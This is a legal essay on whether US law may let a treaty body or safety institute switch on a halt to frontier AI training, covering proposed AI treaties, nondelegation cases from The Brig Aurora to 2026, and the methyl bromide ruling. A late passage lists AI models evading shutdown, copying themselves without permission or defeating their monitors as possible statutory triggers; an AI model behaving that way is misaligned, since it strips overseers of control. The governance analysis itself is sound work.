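# Constitutional limits on letting an international body activate domestic legal obligations

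## What does it mean for an outside body to activate a legal duty, and who proposes it for AI?

A legislature can pass a law whose duties take effect only when someone else reports, judges or orders something. That trigger usually comes from a minister or agency of the same government, but it can also come from an outside body, such as a committee of treaty members or a foreign expert institute. Constitutions limit what the legislature may hand over to an outside body. In the United States, the main limit is the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not give away its legislative power. In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court requires parliament to keep control over the powers it lets outside bodies use. These limits now bear on a proposed AI treaty that would require companies to stop training their most advanced models once experts conclude that humans are close to losing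 control of them.

This arrangement is meant to save time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that AI moves very fast while "policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly", as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Treaties are slower still, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, found that some researchers think nobody will manage to negotiate and ratify one in the short to medium term.

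But Amodei has also argued that a law drafted in 2023 or 2024 ran a high risk of being useless, because nobody yet knew what form AI's dangers would take or how to test for them.

A dormant duty is meant to avoid both problems. The legislature does the slow work in advance by debating and passing the law, setting penalties, and providing for an agency to enforce them, but it leaves open the date on which the duty begins. The trigger is the event that makes the duty binding. Here the duty is a halt, which would legally require AI developers to stop training models above some level of capability or computing power.

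The conditional form comes from company policy. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer whose model has a dangerous "tripwire" capability must have certain safeguards in place, and delays deployment or development until it does. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about whether the danger is two years away or fifty can agree on what should happen if it arrives. In 2024 these were mostly voluntary promises, and the company that made the promise also decided whether the condition had been met. Once the promise becomes law, someone else has to decide that, and the choice of who decides raises the constitutional question.

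### Duties between states and duties on companies

A treaty is a promise between states. Suppose one reads "each party shall prevent training runs above a certain size". Governments sign it and then ratify it, which means formally accepting that it binds their states. Before ratifying, an American president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, while in Germany parliament passes an approval act. Once it ratifies the treaty, the United States owes the other parties a duty to prevent those training runs.

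Even after the United States ratifies a treaty, a laboratory in California may have no legal duty to follow it. If the laboratory starts a training run the treaty forbids, the United States has broken its promise and other governments can complain, but an American prosecutor has no offense to charge. Normally an implementing statute, which is an ordinary domestic law, turns the state's promise into duties for people and companies. The United States passed one in 1998 for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Congress amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Canada's statute for the nuclear test-ban treaty, which Justice Canada publishes, contains typical provisions, such as definitions of inspectors and of the treaty's monitoring system, a responsible minister, and a "National Authority".

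Some treaty provisions need no such statute because courts apply them directly, as they would a domestic law. Lawyers call these provisions self-executing. A provision that requires governments to prohibit something is unlikely to qualify, because it leaves them to define the offense and set the penalty.

A decision by a treaty body (a committee, meeting of parties or agency that a treaty sets up and empowers) can change what states owe each other without changing any company's duties. It changes a company's duties only if domestic law gives it that effect, typically through a sentence in the implementing statute such as "and any limit the agency may set from time to time". Most of the constitutional difficulty comes from that sentence, and a treaty's text alone doesn't settle how a country will write it.

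### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed this treaty in 2024. Its signatories, which should include at least the United States and China, would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. AI safety institutes, which several governments have created to test advanced models, would set that threshold. The Observatory chose them because they know how to evaluate models and, as public bodies, are independent of the mostly private labs.

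Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Observatory, added details a year later. The institutes would set a threshold of computing power, decide how to calculate it and revise it over time. They would test models above the threshold during development, at intervals they approve themselves. They "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunction or malicious use. If they conclude that it does, "states parties should ensure its development is paused", and the states are ultimately responsible for enforcement.

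Under that fairly clear division of labor, the institutes judge and the states stop the company. The paper's abstract instead gives an international network of institutes "authority to pause development", which would cut the state out of the decision. The discrepancy hardly matters for a political proposal, but it matters a great deal to a constitutional lawyer, because giving a verdict that a government must act on is a smaller power than giving commands to a company.

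It is also unclear which institute would judge which model. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may get deep access only to models from its own jurisdiction, so the others would have to recognize its results. The American institute would then judge American labs, and for the United States it would hardly be an outside body, since it would be an executive agency applying a statute. If the network instead decided jointly, British, Japanese and perhaps Chinese officials would have a say in whether an American company could continue a training run. The paper doesn't choose between these arrangements or discuss domestic constitutional law.

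### The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building superintelligence with present methods would lead to human extinction. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book online, is much more detailed than the Observatory's proposal, and its main provisions are unconditional. It would immediately ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, the count of arithmetic steps in training) and further training of existing models above $10^{23}$. The drafters considered smaller steps now that would keep open the option of a shutdown later, but they advise against this because they think the situation is already out of hand and doubt that it will get much clearer before it is too late. This is a serious objection to any dormant duty,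 since such a duty depends on someone recognizing in time that it should be activated.

Even so, the draft provides for many decisions by outside bodies that would change what companies may do. It creates an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs: a Conference, an Executive Council and a Director-General. Every party has one vote in the Conference. The Executive Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Executive Council appoints the Director-General, who heads the technical staff.

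Article IV, which If Anyone Builds It also publishes on a separate page, requires governments to report training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP before they begin. A run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within thirty days, although the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. If its monitoring then shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can order a pause of that run, or of a whole class of runs, until it deems them safe to continue. The article does not specify which organ issues the order or whether the order goes to the government or directly to the company. It allows only governments to appeal, and only against excessive delay.

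Under Article III, the Director-General can change the thresholds immediately, for thirty days, where waiting would pose a security risk. A longer change needs the Executive Council, which seeks consensus and, failing that, decides after 24 hours by a majority of the members present and voting. A quorum is two thirds of the Council, or ten members, and the permanent members have guaranteed seats but no veto. If only ten members attend, six governments could therefore lower the limit that binds American laboratories while the American member votes against. Changing the body of the treaty is far harder because a single party can block an amendment, but a new threshold doesn't count as an amendment.

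The draft shows more awareness of domestic law than the Observatory's paper does. Article IX obliges each party to create or empower a domestic agency and to enact whatever statutes it needs to punish forbidden AI research, and the notes cite the American implementing laws for chemical weapons and ozone as precedents. Where the notes turn to the US Constitution, they discuss property and speech: the government might have to pay compensation under the Takings Clause when it gathers privately owned chips into monitored facilities, and secrecy rules for research raise an unresolved First Amendment question. Neither point concerns whether Congress may let an international agency decide what is illegal. The drafters do expect reluctance to give an international organization this much authority, but they treat it as a matter of trust and political viability. (They also say plainly that they are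 not well versed in international law.)

A later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is a 2026 conference paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It keeps the $10^{24}$ and $10^{22}$ thresholds but gives the decision to a smaller group, a Council that begins with two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is quickest to adapt when few parties have to consent to a change. The full 2025 text behind the conference paper, which has the same title, also replaces the first draft's "shall not develop" with "does not develop". "Shall" is the usual verb for a binding obligation, so the new wording probably makes a court even less likely to treat the text as self-executing.

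### Three kinds of trigger

Together, these texts describe three ways an outside body might bring a halt into force. The sample clauses below show how each might appear in a domestic statute. The numbers are placeholders, and "the Agency" is whatever outside body the legislature has picked.

With a finding trigger, the statute sets a measurable threshold and the outside body only reports whether it has been met:

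> From the tenth day after the Agency reports that any AI model has scored 80 percent or more on the self-replication test in Schedule 1, no person may train a model using more than $10^{26}$ FLOP.

A judgment trigger replaces the measurement with a broad standard:

> No person may train a model using more than $10^{26}$ FLOP while a determination by the Agency is in force that such training poses an unacceptable risk of loss of human control.

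Under an order trigger the outside body decides who must stop, what they must stop and for how long:

> Every developer shall comply with any order of the Agency to pause a training run or a class of training runs, for as long as the order provides.

In the first clause, the legislature makes nearly every choice. It sets the test, the passing score and the consequence, and the halt lasts until the legislature repeals it. In the second, it sets the consequence but leaves open how much risk is too much. The third contains little beyond a duty to obey. The judgment clause follows the recommendations of Scholefield and colleagues, and the order clause follows both their abstract and the pause power in Article IV. The fixed thresholds in Article IV are the nearest model for a finding trigger, but only until someone uses the Article III power to change them.

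Findings of fact are harder to separate from judgments than the clauses suggest. The Carnegie primer points out that a model can seem to lack a capability in testing and then show it under different prompts, after further training or with better tools. An agency that reports a score has therefore already decided how thoroughly to test for the capability. Putting a number in the statute doesn't necessarily remove the need for judgment. The Observatory's 2024 proposal suggested that labs could go on developing general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of loss of control was below, for example, 0.002 percent a year. No accepted method exists for measuring that risk, so a body applying the threshold would have to use its own judgment to estimate the percentage.

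Whichever of the three clauses it uses, a legislature has two further choices. First, the Agency may be national, like a country's own safety institute; joint, like a council of the United States and China; or international, like the Superintelligence Agency with its 15-member Council. Second, the law may require a confirming act, meaning a decision by a domestic official or by parliament that must follow the Agency's decision before any company is bound. A sentence such as "This duty begins when the Secretary of Commerce publishes the Agency's decision" would add this requirement.

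How much it matters that a domestic official must confirm an outside body's decision depends on whether the official may refuse, and on what happens if the official does nothing. A recent American framework shows why the second point matters. It would require CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, to evaluate each frontier model before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release one if CAISI missed its deadline. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of comments on that framework, the requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. A confirmation requirement that lapses when an official runs out of time would have the same weakness.

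### The political position in late 2026

Support for some means of slowing AI development has grown considerably in 2026, much of it from inside the industry. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The letter does not call for a pause, or specify what event would start one or which body would declare it. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz thinks the narrow request let people sign who don't believe the time to act has come.

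On November 30, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. The trigger would be domestic, because outsiders would supply evidence but the American government would decide. Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also give the government the power to block dangerous models.

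On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these topics is itself a trigger for legal duties, though the compact could eventually include one under any of them.

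The US government can already keep a finished model off the market without a new law. Fortune reported that export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of service for several weeks in 2026, and that officials' findings about GPT-5.6 forced OpenAI to delay its full release. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that new legislation has largely stalled in Congress. That may change in January, when the Democrats take control of both chambers, although the White House could be unreceptive to any bill they pass.

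## Can Congress pass a law that takes effect only when someone else finds a fact?

Congress can pass such a law, and the Supreme Court first upheld one in 1813. In that case, and in the others that built the doctrine, an American official found the fact. Whether a foreign committee could do so is harder to answer, and depends partly on why the Court saw no harm in letting American officials do it.

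Article I, section 1 of the Constitution gives Congress "all legislative Powers" that the Constitution grants. The section doesn't expressly forbid Congress to delegate those powers, but the Supreme Court has long inferred a ban from the fact that the Constitution assigns them to Congress. An absolute ban would be unworkable, because officials who carry out a law always have to decide something Congress left open. Justice Antonin Scalia therefore thought that disputes about delegation were over "a question of degree", as Justice Brett Kavanaugh recalled in his concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

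### Three trade laws, 1813 to 1928

The least controversial case is contingent legislation, a statute that is complete when Congress passes it but operates only if some later fact occurs. During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain and France each interfered with American ships trading with the other. In 1810 Congress provided that if one country stopped and the other did not follow within three months, an expired ban on trade would revive against the country that held out. The president had to declare by proclamation that the first country had stopped. James Madison declared in November 1810 that France had done so, and the ban on British goods revived the following February. The government then seized a British cargo that reached New Orleans on the brig *Aurora*. The cargo's owner objected that Congress had given a presidential proclamation the force of law.

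In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the Court rejected this objection in a few lines. It saw no reason why Congress should not revive a law "either expressly or conditionally, as their judgment should direct". Congress had chosen the ban, the possible targets and the condition, and Madison only announced that the condition had been met. Few American precedents are closer to a dormant halt. The case also shows a danger of this method. Historians generally think Napoleon had misled Madison, and the French kept capturing American ships. Because the statute tied the ban to the president's declaration, the importer lost his goods even though the declaration was probably wrong.

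The tariff of 1890 gave the president more to decide. It let in sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides free of duty. If a country that exported them taxed American products at rates the president deemed "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", he had to suspend the exemption for that country for as long as he thought just. Duties already set in the statute, such as three cents a pound on coffee, then applied. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), Marshall Field & Co. and other importers argued that this made the president a legislator. The majority replied that he was a "mere agent of the law-making department", whose job was to ascertain and declare the event on which Congress had made its own decision depend. That description is a stretch, because the president had to judge whether a foreign country's duties were unreasonable. Two justices rejected it and wrote that Congress had handed over legislative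 power, though they agreed with the outcome.

Under the tariff of 1922, Congress left the rate open too. The government's Tariff Commission investigated what an article cost to produce in the United States and in the main competing country. The president then raised or lowered the duty, by at most half, to make up the difference. Calvin Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, and an importer sued. In *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote for a unanimous Court that Congress may confer such a power if it lays down "an intelligible principle" that the "person or body" using the power must follow. Here the principle was to equalize production costs.

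Between 1813 and 1928, the finder's task grew from announcing an event to calculating a tax rate. The Court approved each step, even though finding a "fact" could by then require considerable judgment.

### The two failures of 1935

The Court has found a limit in only two cases, and in both Congress had given almost no instructions. Both cases arose from the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, an early New Deal statute. One section let the president ban interstate shipments of oil that producers had pumped in excess of state quotas. Congress did not say when he should impose the ban, and it did not require him to find any fact first. The Court struck the section down in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*.

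A few months later the Court unanimously struck down another part of the same statute in *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*. That part let trade groups draft "codes of fair competition" for their industries, and the codes became binding, with criminal penalties, once the president approved them. The code at issue covered wages, hours and sales practices in New York's live poultry trade. Congress had not defined fair competition, so a code could include nearly anything. Justice Benjamin Cardozo, the only dissenter in *Panama Refining*, called this "delegation running riot".

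Madison's power in 1810 was at least as drastic as the power over oil, since he could cut off trade with a major economy, but Congress had told him when to use it. An order trigger would let someone else decide who must stop training and for how long. If Congress set no standard for those decisions, the trigger would have the same defect as the oil provision.

These two rulings are still the only ones in which the Court has struck down a statute for giving away legislative power without enough guidance. The *Harvard Law Review* comment *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), on the 2025 telephone case of the same name, notes this and calls the doctrine "remarkably lax".

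### The test as the Court restated it in 2025

That case was about telephone subsidies. Since 1996 carriers have had to pay into a fund that supports service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress did not fix the amount, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) recalculates every quarter. For the first quarter of 2022 it was 25.2 percent of each carrier's projected revenue. The nonprofit Consumers' Research argued that the charge was a tax and that Congress therefore had to set a rate or a cap.

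In June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected the argument by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the intelligible principle test requires Congress to make clear "the general policy" an agency must pursue and "the boundaries" of its power, with standards that allow courts and the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed them. The telephone statute met the test because it requires the FCC to raise an amount "sufficient" for the program, which the majority read as both a minimum and a maximum, and specifies who may receive subsidies and for what sort of service.

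Kagan reasoned that a numerical limit can be set so high that it leaves an agency almost boundless power, and that a statute without one can still confine the agency tightly. Congress therefore doesn't have to put a FLOP threshold or a test score into a halt statute, and including one doesn't guarantee that the statute is valid. The majority also had no objection to Congress describing telephone service as "evolving" and leaving the FCC to keep up with technology. An AI statute would need to give regulators similar latitude, since a test that is hard for today's models may be trivial for next year's.

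The required guidance grows with the size of the power, which is less helpful for a halt. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court said an agency needs more guidance to take action that will "affect the entire national economy" than to define a country grain elevator. The Yale Journal on Regulation's blog puts this proportionality first in its list of the test's limits. A halt on all frontier training would surely be at the demanding end of the scale, but even there the Court has not asked for much. In *Whitman*, the justices unanimously let the Environmental Protection Agency set nationwide air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health".

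### Justice Gorsuch's stricter version

Six years before the telephone case, the doctrine had seemed about to become much stricter. *Gundy v. United States* (2019) concerned a statute that required sex offenders to register. Congress had let the attorney general decide whether and how the requirement applied to the roughly half a million people convicted before the statute passed. The Court upheld this by five votes to three, but only four justices agreed on the reasons. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote but said he would reconsider the whole approach if a majority would join him.

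Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas. Gorsuch thought later judges had turned Taft's passing phrase into a far more permissive test than Taft intended. Under Gorsuch's test, Congress must make the policy decisions itself whenever it regulates private conduct, but officials may fill in details. Congress may also give them tasks that are not legislative, such as those within the president's own constitutional powers. Finally, Congress may make the application of a rule "depend on executive fact-finding".

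Gorsuch based this last permission on *The Brig Aurora* and the example of the Brooklyn Bridge, which Congress had approved on condition that the secretary of war found it would not obstruct shipping. To decide whether a law involved only fact-finding, he would check whether Congress had specified the facts officials must consider and the criteria for measuring them. Above all, he would ask whether Congress or the executive had made the policy judgment.

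Contingent legislation therefore survives even the strictest test that any current justice supports. That test has also lost support and now has three votes. In 2025 Thomas again joined Gorsuch in dissent in the telephone case, and Alito joined them, but Roberts voted with the majority. So did Kavanaugh, who had taken no part in *Gundy* but had written soon afterwards that Gorsuch's dissent in that case might deserve further consideration. A halt could stay dormant for years, though, and different justices may rule on it.

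Read literally, "executive fact-finding" excludes treaty bodies and foreign institutes. Older formulas were broader. Taft wrote of a "person or body", and in 1935 the Court said that Congress could leave fact-finding to "selected instrumentalities". One can also argue that a finder who only reports a fact makes no law, so it doesn't matter under Article I who the finder is. Congress has let foreign decisions determine what Americans may do. In 1810, for example, the right to import British goods depended on how Napoleon treated American shipping.

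But Napoleon's act affected the importer's duty only through an American official's finding, and the same is true of the other early cases. Foreign governments had a slightly larger role in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Congress had authorized the president to ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. He had to consult other American republics before making that finding, but the decision was his. *Gundy* involved no outside finder, so Gorsuch's adjective probably shouldn't carry much weight in either direction. The more serious objections to a foreign finder come from other parts of the Constitution.

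### What the tariff ruling adds

*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the Supreme Court decided on February 20, 2026, concerned a much larger power. President Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on goods from nearly every trading partner. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property to deal with an emergency that originates largely abroad. He changed the rates repeatedly, and the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. The government collected more than $200 billion, according to *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (Levin, 2026).

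The Court held, six to three, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The majority interpreted the statute and did not decide whether Congress could give the president that power. Kavanaugh noted in dissent that no justice relied on the nondelegation doctrine.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about the reasoning. Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett used the major questions doctrine, under which officials who claim a power of extraordinary economic and political importance must show that Congress clearly gave it to them. The Court had earlier used the doctrine to block the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people. Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. She counted nine verbs and eleven types of transaction in the relevant provision, which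 combine into 99 powers, and observed that none of the 98 besides the one in dispute raises revenue.

It is therefore unclear how strong the major questions doctrine now is. Barrett joined that part of Roberts's opinion but regards the doctrine as a way of reading words in context, while Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's powers under Article I. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito accept the doctrine but thought IEEPA clear enough to satisfy it. They would not apply it to foreign affairs, and Kavanaugh counts at most three of the nine justices who would. Levin thinks the doctrine looks "more tenuous" after the ruling.

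A halt statute would carry out a treaty, so the government would probably argue that it concerns foreign affairs and that courts should therefore give Congress more room to delegate. The Supreme Court opinions contain three different responses to that argument.

Kavanaugh took the most generous view of delegation. He argued that presidents need flexibility in foreign affairs and that Congress has given it to them in broad terms since the founding. In his view, the nondelegation doctrine still applies in this area but demands less. He found enough guidance in IEEPA because it requires the president to declare an emergency, identify an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, and report to Congress. He accepted that foreign policy measures usually have large effects at home, but stressed that tariffs do not apply to goods made in America. A halt, by contrast, would apply mainly to computing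 done in America.

Gorsuch would relax the rules only where the president has constitutional powers of his own that overlap with those of Congress, as when he commands troops in a war that Congress has authorized. He does not think a foreign purpose is enough, and pointed out that the Court had applied the major questions doctrine to domestic rules about climate change and COVID-19, although both are global problems. The president can negotiate an AI treaty, but he has no obvious constitutional power of his own to tell a company in California to stop training a model, so Gorsuch would probably treat a law requiring a halt as ordinary domestic legislation.

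Thomas's theory gave the president the most power in the tariff case but might give him the least in a halt case. He believes the only power the Constitution forbids Congress to delegate is its "core legislative power", the power to make rules under which the government can take away life, liberty or property. Importing goods was a privilege at the founding, he argued, so Congress can let the president set tariffs with no guidance at all. But Thomas places the regulation of commerce among the states, backed by fines or prison, inside the core, and he wrote that such powers "cannot be delegated even if Congress delegates them unambiguously". A ban on training models in American data centers would almost certainly fall inside the core too. On his view, Congress could let the president decide whether to block chip imports, but not whether a domestic laboratory may use its own chips.

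### How explicit a halt statute has to be

The safest course is for Congress to write the prohibition itself. A statute letting an agency "regulate advanced AI systems in the interest of national security" might well cover testing, licensing and reporting, but a company would argue, citing the tariff ruling, that it does not clearly cover stopping the whole industry. That argument would be hard to make against a statute under which "no person may train a model using more than $10^{26}$ FLOP" once a condition is met. Gorsuch denied demanding particular words and said that "tax on imported goods" would have been clear enough for tariffs. Language as plain as the sample halt clauses should satisfy all nine justices on this point, whichever theory of interpretation they hold.

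A vaguer law would not survive just because it addressed an emergency. The government asked the Supreme Court to exempt emergency statutes from the major questions doctrine, and Roberts refused, in a part of his opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined. Roberts also stressed how carefully Congress had limited the tariff powers it did grant. One statute caps the surcharge at 15 percent for 150 days, and others require investigations and public hearings first. A halt with a fixed duration and a required procedure would resemble those laws, while an open-ended halt would look more like the power the president claimed under IEEPA.

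The ruling also makes it riskier to impose a halt without a new statute. Officials have already applied export controls to finished models. Using them to forbid domestic training altogether would be a new and far larger claim under an old law, and in major questions cases, claims of that kind have most often led the Court to rule against the government.

In the same term the Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned whether Congress may protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the president. Emily Bremer, a law professor at Notre Dame, expects the decision to reshape administrative law, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court’s 2025-2026 Regulatory Term* (2026). The case was about who controls an agency rather than how much guidance the agency needs. But in the telephone case Kavanaugh wrote that giving policymaking power to agencies the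 president does not control raises "substantial questions" under Article II, which vests executive power in the president. A halt statute can avoid that problem by giving the finding to an ordinary department.

### Two halt clauses with an American finder

CAISI, the government's testing center, is a convenient example because it is part of the Department of Commerce. Suppose Congress designates it as "the Agency" in the sample clauses.

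The finding trigger, which starts the ban when CAISI reports a score of 80 percent on the self-replication test, is very close to the one in *The Brig Aurora*. Congress has chosen the danger, the measurement, the threshold and the consequence, and CAISI only reports the score. The clause easily passes the intelligible principle test. It should also pass Gorsuch's test, because Congress has made the policy judgment itself and specified both the fact and the criterion for measuring it. Neither test requires 80 percent to be a sensible threshold.

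A challenger would point to the judgment involved in the measurement, such as CAISI's choice of how thoroughly to test. That judgment is unlikely to invalidate the clause. Coolidge's officials had to choose accounting methods before they could compare the costs of making barium dioxide, and the Court called that executing a law. Gorsuch cited the tariffs of 1890 and 1922 as evidence that presidents have not traditionally had the unlimited power claimed under IEEPA, so he seems willing to accept some judgment in a finding. The clause would be more vulnerable if Congress let CAISI replace the test or change the passing score, because the agency would then be choosing the condition as well as reporting on it.

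The judgment trigger, which depends on CAISI finding the risk "unacceptable", is a closer case, but it would probably survive the Court's current test. The general policy is clear enough, and the boundaries are fairly tight because CAISI could only switch one prohibition on or off, for training above one size. The Court has upheld vaguer standards with wide effects, including a power to license broadcasters in the "public interest".

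The word "unacceptable" could still cause trouble, perhaps less by leading a court to strike down the statute than by leading it to change what the statute means. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, the justices behind the leading opinion read a safety statute as requiring the government to show a "significant" risk before it acted, partly because a looser reading might have made the statute an unconstitutional delegation. They did not insist on mathematical precision, but they did want evidence about the size of the risk. A court could save a halt statute in the same way, but CAISI might then be unable to use it, because it would have to show the size of a risk that nobody yet knows how to measure.

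Gorsuch's test would probably defeat the clause, because Congress would have left CAISI to decide how much danger to accept in exchange for the benefits of more capable AI, which is plainly a policy judgment. The government's best historical reply is a 1794 act of the Third Congress, which Thomas and Kavanaugh both cite. It let George Washington use his own judgment to halt shipping. When Congress was not in session, he could detain every ship in American ports, including American ships, whenever "in his opinion, the public safety shall so require". But ships in port were largely a matter of foreign commerce, where Gorsuch might find an overlapping presidential power and where Thomas thinks Congress may delegate freely. A training run in an American data center is not foreign commerce, so the precedent would be most persuasive to Kavanaugh, who is also the most likely of the three to side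 with the government without it.

Congress could strengthen the clause by listing what CAISI must consider, such as whether models have evaded shutdown, copied themselves without permission or defeated the systems that monitor them. If Congress also required CAISI to find one of those facts before acting, the clause would come close to a finding trigger, but it would no longer cover dangers Congress had not foreseen.

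## What did US courts do when a treaty body's decision was put before them?

US courts declined to enforce such decisions, without deciding whether the Constitution would have allowed them to. In 2006 a federal appeals court interpreted the Clean Air Act to mean that the yearly decisions of an ozone treaty's members were not enforceable in American courts. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind Texas, because neither a treaty nor a statute had made it American law. Both rulings depended heavily on the wording of the treaties and statutes involved, and Congress could word a halt statute very differently.

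### The methyl bromide exemptions

The earlier case, the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), concerned methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. The gas also destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, and under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005. Farmers still had no good substitute for some purposes, so the ban has an exception for "uses agreed by them to be critical uses". "Them" means the treaty's members, who meet every year to decide which uses qualify and how much gas each country may produce for those uses.

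The Clean Air Act, which carries out the treaty, lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempt critical uses, but only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol".

In February 2003 the United States asked the other members for about 10,000 metric tons in 2005, covering sixteen uses. Two expert groups reviewed the request, the members deadlocked that November, and they settled the matter at a special meeting in March 2004. They allowed the United States 8,942 tons, of which 7,659 could be new production or imports and the other 1,283 had to come from gas already in storage. They also set conditions, under which each country "should ensure" that users had taken every feasible step to reduce their need and that they got new gas only when existing stocks fell short.

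The EPA adopted both tonnages in a regulation. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued because the agency had largely ignored the conditions. The country's stockpile was apparently at least as large as the whole allowance for 2005, yet the EPA did not subtract it from new production. It also let non-critical users draw on the stockpile and did not recheck whether 8,942 tons was the smallest feasible amount. The EPA replied that it had kept to the numbers and that the rest of the decision was "hortatory", meaning encouragement rather than command.

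The court first dismissed the case, in March 2006, because the added health risk to any one NRDC member seemed trivial. It reversed itself in August after new evidence suggested that the regulation would give skin cancer to two to four of the group's nearly half a million members. It therefore had to decide whether the treaty parties' decisions were law.

### How the court reasoned

NRDC argued that Congress had ordered the EPA to follow the Protocol, which left the exemptions to the members' later agreement. On this view, the members' agreement limited what the EPA could do, and a court could overturn a regulation that exceeded those limits as "not in accordance with law".

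Judge Raymond Randolph, who wrote for the court, thought the decisions could be law only if Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or let the members amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. Both were doubtful, so treating the decisions as law would raise "serious constitutional questions" about delegation, the procedure for making federal law, and the separation of powers.

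Randolph avoided those questions by reading the Act and the Protocol as creating "an ongoing international political commitment". Other governments could complain if the United States broke it, but nobody could enforce it in an American court. When a statute can reasonably be read in two ways and one might be unconstitutional, American courts generally choose the other, as the leading opinion did in the benzene case.

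Randolph then had to show that this meaning was plausible. Nothing in the Protocol suggested that the members' decisions would bind domestic courts. The EPA had described the decisions as interpretations of the treaty, and courts do use later agreements to clarify unclear terms, but Randolph found nothing to clarify. The details of the exemption "are not ambiguous", he wrote. "They are nonexistent." The members were filling gaps, and in the Protocol they had accepted an "agreement to agree", which courts usually refuse to enforce in contract law. The later agreement might be enforceable if it were itself a contract, which between states would mean a treaty, but nobody thought the yearly decisions were treaties.

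The members' behavior supported the same conclusion. When they met to set the 2006 exemptions, well after the EPA's regulation had taken effect, they did not criticize the United States or begin the Protocol's procedure for dealing with violations.

Randolph illustrated the point with an imaginary treaty in which the United States, Germany and France agree to conserve fossil fuel but do not specify how. Their representatives later meet at the United Nations and agree on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour on major highways. Randolph wrote that "[n]o one would say that United States law has thus been made".

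### The holding, the concurrence and the missing ruling on adjustments

The court held that the members' decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. NRDC therefore lost, whether or not the EPA had departed from what the members agreed. The court ruled on the meaning of one statute. Its constitutional doubts influenced that ruling, but it never decided whether they were justified. A case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), classes these doubts as dicta, remarks that do not bind later courts.

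Readers can easily miss the distinction. Julian Ku, a law professor whose work Randolph cited, announced the ruling in Opinio Juris' *DC Circuit Rejects Delegation to International Environmental Institutions* (2006). The title goes further than the court did, but in the text Ku refers more carefully to what the court "suggested would be an impermissible delegation". Randolph also left open the possibility that Congress could give later side agreements legal force, since he wrote that they are not the law of the land "without congressional action". He did not explain what sort of action would be enough, or whether it would be constitutional.

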